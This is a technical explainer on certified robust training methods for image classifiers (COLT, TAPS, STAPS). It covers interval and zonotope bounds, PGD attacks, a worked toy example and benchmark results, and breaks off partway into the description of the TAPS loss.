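# Certified training that bounds a network's early layers and attacks its later layers: COLT, TAPS and STAPS

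## The training problem and why a network is split

Certified training methods train neural networks so that a program can later prove, for a given input, that no small change to that input changes the network's answer. The field grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that look ordinary to a person but that a network misclassifies. Very small changes to an image fool an ordinarily trained classifier with high probability. A developer can search for adversarial examples and train on them, but a search that finds none does not prove that none exist.

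COLT, TAPS and STAPS are certified training methods that split a network in two. During training, COLT and TAPS compute a region containing every value the early layers can output when the input changes slightly, then run an attack inside that region to train the later layers. STAPS does the same but starts from only a small part of the permitted input changes, so its region can miss some of those values. Bounding and attacking are both older methods for training a whole network, but bounding tends to overestimate the worst-case loss and attacking tends to underestimate it.

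### The worst-case loss

A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, its list of pixel values) and computes one number per class, the logit. Its prediction is the class with the highest logit. Around $x$ lies the set of perturbed inputs that the network ought to withstand:

$$B(x,\epsilon)=\{x' : |x'_i-x_i|\le\epsilon \text{ for every coordinate } i\}$$

The literature calls this set an $\ell_\infty$ ball, after the norm that defines it, although its shape is a box. Each pixel value can change by up to $\epsilon$, independently of the others. Typical radii for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, are 2/255 and 8/255 when pixel values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. These radii equal two and eight steps on the usual 256-level colour scale. A network is robust at $x$ if it assigns the correct class $y$ to every input in the ball.

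Training needs a number that varies gradually, and the cross-entropy loss supplies one. With $o_i$ for the logit of class $i$,

$$\mathcal{L}(x',y)=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}\exp(o_i-o_y)\Big)$$

Only the differences between the wrong logits and the right one matter. When all of them lie far below zero the loss is close to 0, and as soon as one wrong logit draws level with the right one the loss is at least $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The worst-case loss is the highest value of $\mathcal{L}$ anywhere in the ball, so a worst-case loss under 0.69 means that the network is robust at that input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the average worst-case loss the target of training:

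$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)}\mathcal{L}(x',y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The outer minimization is ordinary training. Solving the inner maximization exactly is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, so every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Training would need to solve it for every image on every pass through the data. Practical methods therefore estimate the inner maximum, and they differ mainly in whether the estimate errs low or high.

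A network with two inputs and two classes is small enough to solve by hand. Its unperturbed input is $(1, 0)$ and the radius is 0.5, so $x_1$ ranges over $[0.5, 1.5]$ and $x_2$ over $[-0.5, 0.5]$.

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$
$$u_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1+z_2-2),\qquad u_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1-z_2)$$
$$d=2u_1+u_2-3.5$$

ReLU, the usual non-linear step in such networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The output $d$ is the wrong class's logit minus the right class's, so a negative $d$ means a correct prediction.

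Inside the ball, $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ are both nonnegative, so the first pair of ReLUs changes nothing, and $u_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-2)$ and $u_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2)$. Both are largest at the corner $x=(1.5, 0.5)$, where each equals 1 and $d=2+1-3.5=-0.5$. Since this worst-case $d$ is negative, the network is robust at this input, with a worst-case loss of $\ln(1+e^{-0.5})\approx0.47$. At the unperturbed input, $d$ is $-3.5$ and the loss is about 0.03.

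### Estimating from below: an attack

Adversarial training estimates the worst case by attacking the network. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point of the ball and repeats one step:

$$x'_{n+1}=\Pi\big(x'_n+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\mathcal{L}(x'_n,y))\big)$$

The sign of the gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ in each coordinate indicates whether increasing that coordinate raises or lowers the loss. At each step, PGD uses only this sign to move every coordinate by the step size $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss, then applies the projection $\Pi$ to clip the result back into the ball. After a fixed number of steps, training adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the final point. That point is in the ball, so its loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

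The gap between the attack's result and the true maximum depends on the starting point and the shape of the loss. In the example network, $d$ rises with $x_1$ only where $x_1>1$, and with $x_2$ only where $x_2>0$. An attack that starts in the quarter of the ball where both conditions hold reaches the true maximum of $-0.5$. If it starts with $x_1>1$ but $x_2<0$, the gradient in $x_2$ is zero and the attack stops at $-1.5$. If it starts with $x_1<1$ and $x_2>0$, it stops at $-2.5$. If it starts with $x_1<1$ and $x_2<0$, the whole gradient is zero and the attack stays at $-3.5$. A single run finds the worst case one time in four, and ten independent runs all miss it about 6% of the time.

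Flat regions that large probably occur only in tiny networks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find points with a much higher loss than PGD does, but conceded that isolated points of this kind might exist where such attacks do not reach.

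*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an attack missing an adversarial example. A small network for handwritten digits still classified an eight correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 restarts at a radius of 0.1, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify it as a two.

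### Estimating from above: intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) errs on the other side. It carries a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network, starting from the ball itself. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, and input bounds $[l,u]$, Gowal and colleagues work with the centre and the radius of each interval:

$$\mu=\tfrac{1}{2}(u+l),\qquad r=\tfrac{1}{2}(u-l)$$
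$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$
$$l'=\mu'-r',\qquad u'=\mu'+r'$$

The matrix $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. An input that strays from its centre by at most $r_j$ can shift output $i$ by at most $|W_{ij}|\,r_j$, and the formula adds these shifts up as if all inputs strayed in the least favourable direction together. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of an interval is enough:

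$$[l',u']\ \mapsto\ [\max(0,l'),\ \max(0,u')]$$

The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary forward passes.

At the last layer a refinement pays off. Suppose a neuron feeds both the right logit and a wrong one. Bounding the two logits separately would let that neuron sit at its upper end in one and at its lower end in the other, which cannot happen. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the final linear layer with the subtraction and bounding each difference $o_i-o_y$ directly, as the formula for $d$ in the example already does. Writing $\bar o^{\Delta}_i$ for the resulting upper bound on the difference for class $i$, the IBP loss is

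$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}\exp(\bar o^{\Delta}_i)\Big)$$

It has the same form as the ordinary cross-entropy, with every wrong class set to its upper bound at once. No input in the ball can produce a higher loss, and a loss with this property is called sound.

In the example network, the first linear layer's output has centre $(1,1)$ and radius $(1,1)$, so both $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie in $[0,2]$. The second layer gives $[-2,2]$ for both neurons, which ReLU cuts to $[0,2]$. The upper bound on $d$ is then $2\cdot2+2-3.5=+2.5$.

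| Quantity | True range | IBP range |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| $z_2$ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| $u_1$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| $u_2$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| $d$ | −3.5 to −0.5 | −3.5 to +2.5 |

The intervals for $z_1$ and $z_2$ are each exact. The error arises because IBP does not track how the two neurons depend on each other. Its region for the pair is the full square $[0,2]\times[0,2]$, but real inputs only produce pairs in the diamond with corners $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, which has half the area. For instance, the corner $(2,2)$ would require $x_1=2$, which is outside the permitted range.

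At that impossible corner, $d$ equals $+0.5$, the highest value on the square and already one unit above the true maximum. The next layer adds the remaining two units because IBP again combines values that no single point can produce together, since $u_1=2$ requires $z=(2,2)$ and $u_2=2$ requires $z=(2,0)$. The overestimate compounds with more layers.

An overestimate this large changes how training updates the weights. The IBP loss for the example is about 2.58, while the true worst-case loss is 0.47. The derivative of the loss with respect to $d$ is about 0.92 at the IBP bound and 0.38 at the true maximum, so each update pushes more than twice as hard as the true worst-case loss would, even though the network is already robust at this input.

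The formula $r'=|W|\,r$ shows that intervals narrow when weights shrink. They also narrow when ReLUs stay switched off, so much of the training pressure to narrow intervals shrinks weights and switches ReLUs off. Small weights and inactive ReLUs do less to tell classes apart. The training loss then constrains the network more than robustness requires, which lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Researchers call this effect over-regularization.

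### What each estimate costs

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) show the size of the benefit in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark for which they trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with many methods and tuned each one systematically. In the table, standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. The next column gives the share it still classifies correctly under strong attacks, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proved that no permitted perturbation changes the class. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

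| Data and radius | Training | Standard (%) | Under attack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.43 | 93.83 | about 0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 98.54 | 94.30 | 93.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |

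The entries "about 0" are based on only the first ten test images, none of which the verifier settled within 1,000 seconds each. The PGD-trained networks may well be robust on most of the images that survived the attacks, but nobody could show it. PGD training lowers the loss at single points but does little to narrow the bounds that a verifier has to compute.

For the IBP-trained networks, by contrast, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is only about a tenth of a percentage point higher than certified accuracy, so nearly every prediction that survived the attack was provably robust. Gowal and colleagues explain that interval bounds are loose on an arbitrary network, but training on them changes the network until they fit it closely.

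On MNIST, IBP training lowers standard accuracy by less than one point. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it lowers standard accuracy by 21 points relative to PGD training, and by 24 relative to the 91.27% that the same network reaches with no robust training. The IBP-trained network is also less accurate under attack there, at 56.10% against 72.41% for the PGD-trained network. The lost standard accuracy is therefore hard to justify as a trade for robustness, since much of it only made the network's robustness easier to prove.

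Some of the gap comes from poor tuning. Kaulen and colleagues searched IBP's training settings more widely and reached 71.40% standard and 55.54% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They chose those settings on the test images, a practice they criticize and say is common in the field, so these results are somewhat inflated. Even so, IBP's standard accuracy is still about 17 points below that of PGD training.

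Training with tighter bounds has worked surprisingly poorly, though it would be the natural remedy if loose bounds are the problem. The zonotopes that COLT uses, for example, are tighter because they can represent dependence between neurons. Yet Gowal and colleagues used intervals to cut the best verified error rate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 78.22% to 67.96%, beating methods with more precise bounds that take more computation.

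Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write that tighter relaxations consistently train worse than IBP. They cite earlier work that attributes this to discontinuities, which make the tighter loss harder to optimize.

"Consistently" seems too strong. In the experiments of Kaulen and colleagues, a well-tuned CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds on the inner layers with tighter linear bounds on the output, clearly outperformed plain IBP at 2/255, reaching 76.78% standard and 59.86% certified accuracy. The two methods were roughly level at 8/255. Still, a more exact bound does not reliably give a better network, which leaves room for another way to lower the estimate.

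### Bounding the early layers and attacking the later ones

The alternative is to propagate intervals through only the early layers and use an adversarial attack on the later ones. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023), which introduced TAPS and STAPS, writes the network as a composition $f=f_C\circ f_E$ of a feature extractor $f_E$ and a classifier $f_C$. The names "bounded segment" for $f_E$ and "attacked segment" for $f_C$ describe more clearly how training treats each part.

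For each training input, TAPS uses IBP to propagate the ball through the bounded segment, which produces a box $[\underline z,\overline z]$ in the space of intermediate values. This box, the latent region, contains every output the bounded segment can produce for a permitted perturbation. PGD then searches the latent region for a point $\hat z$, a latent adversarial example, at which the attacked segment incurs a high loss. Training uses the loss at such points in place of the worst-case loss.

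The latent region contains points that no real input can produce, which can only raise this estimate, and the attack may miss the region's worst point, which can only lower it. These errors partly cancel. The split also stops interval propagation early, so the overestimate compounds over fewer layers. In the example network, cutting after $z$ means the attack searches the square, where it can reach at most $+0.5$, compared with $+2.5$ for full IBP.

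The position of the cut sets the balance between the two errors. The method reduces to IBP if the attacked segment contains no ReLU layers, and essentially becomes PGD training on the input if it contains all of them. IBP has to come before the attack because an attack returns single points, which would give IBP only zero-width intervals to propagate through the later layers.

The attacked segment trains on the worst points of the latent region, including those that no input can reach, so it also learns to tolerate the slack in the bounds. COLT already did this, but it trains the network in stages, and the layers already bounded receive no training signal from the attack. TAPS trains both segments together, so the bounded segment can also learn to produce tighter boxes.

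The phrase "latent adversarial training" now usually refers to a different method, which perturbs hidden activations within a ball whose size the developer chooses freely. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses this method, as does later work on language models, such as *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses an $\ell_2$ radius of 6.0. The ball is not derived from input perturbations, so it may not contain all the activations that a bounded change to the input can cause.

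The latent region derived from the input ball is a true enclosure, but the training loss is still not sound, because the attack inside the region can fail. In the example, the gradient is zero at $z=(0.5,1)$, so PGD started there does not move and returns $-3.5$, well below the true maximum of $-0.5$. The enclosure's overestimate and the attack's underestimate need not be similar in size on a given input, so the result can be above or below the true value. Even so, according to Melis and colleagues, the best current certified training methods all combine attacks with interval bounds in some way, and give up soundness during training to do so.

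COLT, TAPS and STAPS can train with a loss that is not a sound bound on the worst case because the guarantee does not come from the loss. Even a sound loss bounds the worst case only for the training inputs, while users need a proof for new inputs. That proof comes from running a verifier on the trained network, one input at a time, and its validity depends only on the final weights.

An unsound training loss can leave a network with few provably robust inputs, or with robustness that can be proved only by a verifier that needs a lot of computation, but it cannot cause a non-robust input to be certified. In the example network, IBP used as a verifier fails to certify the input because its bound of $+2.5$ is above zero. A complete verifier, which keeps searching until it finds a proof or a counterexample, would establish the true maximum of $-0.5$ and certify the input.

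## Training in stages with convex bounds: COLT

COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training) predates TAPS and STAPS by three years. Balunović and Vechev (2020) introduced it in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, which describes training as a contest between a verifier and an adversary. In each iteration, the verifier encloses a layer's possible outputs in a convex set and uses that set to try to prove that the network is robust. The adversary searches the set for a point where the proof fails, and COLT trains the later layers to classify that point correctly.

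### One layer at a time

COLT works through the network from front to back, in stages:

1. The first stage is adversarial training on the input, as in ordinary PGD training. Every layer learns.
2. COLT then freezes the first layer, so its weights no longer change. For each training image, it computes a zonotope that encloses the first layer's possible outputs.
3. PGD searches the zonotope for a point with a high loss, and training adjusts the remaining layers to lower the loss there.
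4. When the stage ends, COLT freezes the next layer, carries the zonotope through it, and repeats the attack and the training. The last stage trains only the last hidden layer and the output layer.

The frozen layers form the bounded segment and the others form the attacked segment, so each new stage lowers the split point by one. The network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has three convolutional layers with 32, 32 and 128 channels, a fully connected layer of 250 neurons, and an output layer of ten. A ReLU follows every layer except the last, so the split point takes the values 4, 3, 2 and 1. Some papers call this a four-layer network and others a five-layer one, depending on whether they count the output layer. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which built on COLT, trained each of the four stages for 200 epochs,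 or passes through the data.

COLT would train the example network, which has two ReLU layers, in two stages. PGD attacks the input $x$ in the first stage and the values $z$ that the frozen first layer produces in the second.

### Carrying a zonotope through the network

A zonotope is the set of all points

$$a+Ae,\qquad e\in[-1,1]^m$$

The vector $a$ is the centre. Each of the $m$ entries of $e$ is a noise variable that ranges between −1 and 1, and the matrix $A$ determines how far each noise variable moves each neuron. At the input, $a$ is the image and $A$ is $\epsilon$ times the identity matrix, so every pixel has its own noise variable. Xu and colleagues also clip the ball to the valid pixel range, which shifts the centre slightly for pixels close to black or white.

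A linear layer, which includes any convolution, transforms the zonotope exactly:

$$a'=Wa+b,\qquad A'=WA$$

IBP takes absolute values of the weights at every layer. Here the signs survive, so if a noise variable reaches a neuron along two paths with opposite effects, the effects cancel. Absolute values enter only when the method needs bounds for a single neuron:

$$l_i=a_i-\sum_j|A_{ij}|,\qquad u_i=a_i+\sum_j|A_{ij}|$$

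In the example network, the ball is $x_1=1+0.5e_1$ and $x_2=0.5e_2$. The first-layer ReLUs change nothing there, which leaves

$$z=(1+0.5e_1+0.5e_2,\ \ 1+0.5e_1-0.5e_2)$$

This is exactly the diamond of reachable pairs, not IBP's square. The next linear layer's two outputs are therefore $z_1+z_2-2=e_1$ and $z_1-z_2=e_2$, each between −1 and 1. IBP gave −2 to 2 for both because it could not cancel the shared terms.

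The ReLU step is exact for a neuron whose bounds have the same sign. If $l_i\ge0$ the neuron's row of the zonotope stays as it is, and if $u_i\le0$ the row becomes zero. A neuron with $l_i<0<u_i$ is ambiguous: some permitted inputs switch it on and others switch it off. No zonotope can follow the kink, so the rule encloses it in a parallelogram. Dropping the index $i$, let

$$\lambda=\frac{u}{u-l},\qquad \mu=\frac{-ul}{2(u-l)}$$

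Between $l$ and $u$, the ReLU of an input $t$ lies between $\lambda t$ and $\lambda t+2\mu$. The rule therefore scales the neuron's row of $A$ by $\lambda$, changes its centre from $a$ to $\lambda a+\mu$, and adds a new noise variable with coefficient $\mu$ to cover the width of this band. The formula printed by Xu and colleagues leaves out the $+\mu$ in the centre. Without it, the band is too low and misses the true output at both ends of the interval.

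Both second-layer neurons in the example are ambiguous, with $\lambda=0.5$ and $\mu=0.25$. This gives $u_1=0.25+0.5e_1+0.25e_3$ and $u_2=0.25+0.5e_2+0.25e_4$. The final layer combines them into a range for $d$.

| Quantity | True range | IBP range | Zonotope range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$, $z_2$ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Inputs to the second ReLUs | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | −1 to 1 |
| $u_1$, $u_2$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | −0.5 to 1 |
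| $d$ | −3.5 to −0.5 | −3.5 to +2.5 | −5 to −0.5 |

The upper bound on $d$ is exact here, so a verifier that uses zonotopes certifies the input for which IBP failed. The zonotope still contains impossible points, with $u_1$ as low as −0.5, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. This happens because the new noise variable $e_3$ varies independently of $e_1$, while the real output depends only on $e_1$. In a deep network, this slack accumulates with every ambiguous neuron.

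### Attacking over the noise variables

PGD returns to the permitted region by clipping when that region is a box, but when it is a zonotope, finding the nearest permitted point requires solving a small optimization problem for every image at every step.

COLT avoids this by attacking $e$ instead of the neuron values. Every $e$ in the cube gives a point of the zonotope and every point of the zonotope comes from some such $e$, so clipping $e$ to $[-1,1]$ is enough. The chain rule converts the gradient. Xu and colleagues write the step as

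$$e\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(e+\eta A^{\top}\nabla_z\mathcal{L},\,-1,\,1\big),\qquad z=a+Ae$$

with eight steps of size $\eta=0.25$ on CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of size 0.035 on MNIST.

In the example network, $d=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(e_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(e_2)-3.5$ inside the diamond. The gradient at $e=(0.5,0.5)$ points towards larger values of both variables, so an attack starting there ends at $e=(1,1)$, where $z=(2,1)$ and $d=-0.5$. A perfect latent attack on the diamond therefore returns the true worst case, whereas one on IBP's square would return +0.5.

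The attack is no more reliable in the second stage than in the first. No first-layer ReLU is ambiguous, so $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two input perturbations divided by the radius. The second stage therefore repeats the first stage's search in different coordinates and can stall in the same flat regions. The two searches differ once frozen neurons are ambiguous, because the extra noise variables for those neurons let the attack reach points outside the true set.

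### Estimating the bounds by random projection

The ReLU rule uses $l$ and $u$ for every frozen neuron, and computing them requires summing the absolute values along each row of $A$. In the 2/255 network, the first layer outputs 32,768 values from a 3,072-value image, so $A$ has about 100 million entries for a single image before any ambiguous neuron adds a column.

COLT estimates the sums without writing $A$ out. It draws several random vectors $R$ whose entries are independent and follow the standard Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. It then pushes each vector through the frozen layers' weights and ReLU slopes to get $AR$. Entry $i$ of $AR$ also follows a Cauchy distribution, with scale $\sum_j|A_{ij}|$. The median absolute value of such a variable equals its scale, so COLT estimates each sum by taking the median of $|(AR)_i|$ over the draws.

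In *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), De Palma, Bunel and colleagues reimplemented COLT in JAX, a numerical computing library. Medians over large arrays are slow in JAX, so they replaced the median with a geometric mean. They also clipped the random draws to keep training numerically stable.

Both versions can underestimate a sum, which makes the bounds too narrow. The zonotope may then leave out values that real inputs produce, so COLT's latent region is a true enclosure only when the bounds are exact. Underestimates are acceptable in training, but a proof of robustness needs exact or conservative bounds.

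### The loss within a stage

Let $j$ be the number of frozen layers, $Z_j$ the latent region after them, $f^j$ the rest of the network and $\theta^j$ its weights. De Palma and colleagues give COLT's loss for one image as

$$\kappa\Big[\max_{z\in Z_j}\mathcal{L}(f^j(z),y)+\rho_j\sum_i\max(0,-l_i)\max(0,u_i)\Big]$$
$$+\,(1-\kappa)\max_{z\in Z_{j-1}}\mathcal{L}(f^{j-1}(z),y)+\lambda_1\|\theta^j\|_1$$

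PGD estimates both maxima. At the start of a stage, $\kappa$ is 0, so the attack still takes place in the previous stage's region. During the first part of the stage, $\kappa$ rises linearly to 1, which shifts the loss to the new region, one layer deeper. The first stage has no predecessor, so it starts from the ordinary loss on unperturbed images. The gradual change presumably prevents a sudden jump in loss for the remaining layers when the attack can reach new points.

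The sum inside the brackets runs over the neurons of layer $j+1$, the next layer COLT will freeze. The bounds on their values before the ReLU are $l_i$ and $u_i$. Only ambiguous neurons contribute, and each contributes $-l_iu_i$, the area of its parallelogram, which has width $u_i-l_i$ and height $2\mu$. In the example network, the first-layer neurons contribute nothing and each second-layer neuron contributes 1. Lowering the penalty makes the next zonotope tighter before the layer freezes. The last stage sets $\rho_j$ to zero because no zonotope follows. The final term, an $\ell_1$ penalty with weight $\lambda_1$, favours small weights in all layers still being trained.

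COLT also trains the network for a larger perturbation radius than the one the network is meant to withstand. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the training radius was between 1.05 and 1.512 times the target radius, depending on the stage. Each stage can have its own radius, regularization weight $\rho_j$ and learning rate. De Palma and colleagues, who judge the method relatively hard to deploy, report that Balunović and Vechev tuned these three values for the first stage and then changed them by fixed amounts at each later one.

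Xu and colleagues describe a simpler loss that omits the area penalty and sums the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image and the loss under attack. Anyone reproducing COLT should check which terms an implementation includes.

### Accuracy, certification and cost

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Balunović and Vechev reported 78.4% standard and 60.5% certified accuracy with COLT. Both figures were more than six points above the best concurrent result, 71.5% and 54.0%, and COLT's network was about one eighth the size. Balunović and Vechev's older project page gives 78.8% and 58.1%, which the published results supersede. Two other groups repeated the COLT training.

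| Radius | Who trained COLT | Standard (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Balunović and Vechev | 78.4 | 60.5 |
| 2/255 | De Palma and colleagues | 78.37 | 61.88 |
| 2/255 | Xu and colleagues | 80.0 | 58.6 |
| 8/255 | Balunović and Vechev | 51.7 | 27.5 |
| 8/255 | De Palma and colleagues | 51.94 | 28.73 |
| 8/255 | Xu and colleagues | 51.3 | 26.7 |

The figures from De Palma and colleagues are means of three runs. Xu and colleagues report 58.6% in one part of their paper and 59.6% in another. These differences are small compared with COLT's lead at 2/255, which looks solid. COLT does not lead at 8/255. CROWN-IBP, which also produced the 54.0% at the smaller radius, reached 54.50% standard and 30.50% certified accuracy there, again with the larger network.

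The certified figures depend on the verifier as well as on the training. Xu and colleagues set out the procedure, which they took over from COLT. For each test image, the verifier first tries linear relaxations alone. If these fail, it encodes the last layer as a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an ambiguous ReLU with input $t$ and output $s$, the constraints are

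$$s\ge0,\quad s\ge t,\quad s\le u\,b,\quad s\le t-l(1-b),\quad b\in\{0,1\}$$

The constraints force $s=t$ when $b=1$ and $s=0$ when $b=0$, so the encoding is exact. But the solver may have to try both values of every $b$, and the number of combinations doubles with each neuron. To limit this, if the second attempt also fails, the verifier encodes at most 50 of the ReLUs after the last convolution this way. For the others, it lets $b$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the constraints into a triangle with half the area of the zonotope's parallelogram. An image that fails all three attempts counts as not certified, even though it may be robust.

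De Palma and colleagues used a complete verifier with a limit of 1,800 seconds per image, which they think probably accounts for their higher certified accuracy. Even so, their COLT networks at 2/255 classified 65.66% of the images correctly under attack, nearly four points more than the verifier could certify. That gap was about a tenth of a point for the IBP-trained network in *CTBENCH*, which was less accurate but easier to verify.

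Both training and certification are slow. The original code took 174,000 seconds, or about 48 hours, to train the 2/255 network on one Nvidia Titan V GPU, and about 12.5 hours to train the 8/255 network, which has one convolutional layer fewer. The TAPS paper also reports a COLT training time of almost two days for a four-layer network. The JAX version needed about 8.5 hours at 2/255, so much of the original training time came from the implementation. Certification requires Gurobi, a commercial solver, and Balunović and Vechev warn that processing all 10,000 test images can take several days.

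### What the frozen layers cannot learn

When the attack finds a latent adversarial example with a high loss, training could either change the later layers so that they classify the point correctly, or change the earlier layers so that the latent region no longer contains it. COLT can only do the first, because no gradient from the latent attack reaches the frozen earlier layers.

The first layer is trained only in the first stage, when the attack runs on real inputs, so a loose enclosure of the layer's outputs does not raise the attack's loss. The enclosure affects that loss only in later stages, when the layer is no longer being trained.

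The area penalty partly compensates for this by tightening each layer just before COLT freezes it. But it applies to every ambiguous neuron in the same way, whether or not that neuron's slack could change the predicted class. It also leaves out neurons that are always on, however widely their outputs range. In the example, the first layer's penalty is zero, and it would still be zero if the layer's outputs ranged over 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 2.

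Freezing the earlier layers keeps the latent region for a given image fixed during a stage, apart from noise in the estimated bounds, so training never has to differentiate through the ReLU rule. This may be why COLT can benefit from tight bounds even though methods that minimize such bounds directly have often trained poorly. TAPS instead trains both segments at once, which requires a gradient connector.

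The networks that Xu and colleagues saved after each stage at 2/255 show how much the later layers achieve on their own. They certified every network and also attacked it at the third ReLU layer, with 150 steps of size 0.01. The table includes their method, MAAR, which trains in the same stages with one additional loss term.

| After stage | COLT: certified (%) | COLT: under latent attack (%) | MAAR: certified (%) | MAAR: under latent attack (%) |
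|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 47.5 | 54.1 | 58.3 |
| 2 | 48.2 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| 3 | 57.7 | 60.8 | 60.7 | 62.0 |
| 4 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 64.7 |

COLT's certified accuracy rises by almost 20 points after the first layer is frozen, so the later layers learn to tolerate much of the slack. Some of the rise may come from longer training, since the table doesn't include a network trained on the first stage's loss for all 800 epochs. The last stage, when only two layers can still change, adds just two points.

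MAAR, or misclassification aware adversarial regularization, starts from a conflict in the loss. If the network misclassifies an unperturbed image, adversarial training pulls the image and its surroundings towards the correct label. Xu and colleagues argue that this makes the network's output around the image less stable. They first replaced the correct label with the network's own prediction for such images. Far fewer correctly classified training images then flipped under attack, but standard accuracy fell steeply. MAAR keeps the correct labels and adds the term

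$$\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the network's vector of class probabilities for the unperturbed image, $p(x')$ is the same vector at the point the attack found, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two differ. The last factor is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability, so the term acts mainly on misclassified images. With $\lambda_2=6$, MAAR reached 77.7% standard and 62.8% certified accuracy at 2/255. Applying the same consistency term equally to all images gave 60.8% certified accuracy, so the weighting accounts for part of the gain. At 8/255, MAAR reached 29.8% certified accuracy, three points higher than the COLT run in the same paper, but its standard accuracy was almost four points lower.

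MAAR's advantage over COLT shrinks from 14 points after the first stage to about three after the last. Evidently, training the early layers better helps most before the later layers have adapted to them. Like COLT, MAAR freezes each layer in turn.

De Palma and colleagues dropped the stages in their method, IBP-R. It attacks only the input, at 1.6 to 2.1 times the target radius, and uses IBP bounds to penalize ambiguous ReLUs in all layers at once. At 2/255 it reached 78.19% standard and 61.97% certified accuracy, about the same as their COLT runs, in less than a third of the time. They tuned IBP-R's settings on the test images but ran COLT with its original ones, which favours IBP-R somewhat. Still, the result makes it doubtful that COLT's accuracy comes from the latent attack, since IBP-R matched it on this network without one, using a larger input radius and a penalty on ambiguous ReLUs,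 both of which COLT also uses.

Fan and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, had already pointed out that a smaller latent adversarial loss does not necessarily mean better certified robustness, and that COLT relies on several regularizers to mitigate this. In the example network, a perfect attack in the diamond gives a loss of 0.47, while IBP's bound for the same weights is +2.5, and lowering that loss need not lower the bound.

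Fan and Li's own method, AdvIBP, trains all layers together on two losses, one from a single-step attack on the input and one from IBP through the whole network. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the weights move along the line halfway between them. If the gradients conflict, AdvIBP favours one loss and removes from its gradient the part that would increase the other. It favours the attack loss if the attack was strong, and the IBP loss otherwise. The coefficients for combining the gradients would bias the update if they were computed from the current batch, so Fan and Li compute them from running averages of earlier gradients.

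AdvIBP certified 33.43% of the CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, about six percentage points more than Balunović and Vechev reported for COLT. The two results come from separate papers rather than a controlled comparison, but they fit the explanation that COLT performs poorly at large radii because it never trains its early layers on the loss that their bounds cause. A larger radius makes more neurons ambiguous, and each ambiguous neuron in a frozen layer adds slack that only the later layers can compensate for.

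## Computing the TAPS loss: intervals first, then an attack

Unlike COLT, TAPS doesn't freeze any layers, so it has to recompute each image's latent region whenever the weights change. It uses a box for this region, which IBP can find with little compute.

### The forward pass

Mao and colleagues compute the loss for one training image in three steps:

1. IBP carries the ball through the bounded segment, which gives the box $[\underline z,\overline z]$.
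2. PGD starts at a random point of this box and searches for a latent adversarial example $\hat z$, clipping each step to the box.
3. The attacked segment turns $\hat z$ into logit differences, and the cross-entropy formula turns those into a loss.

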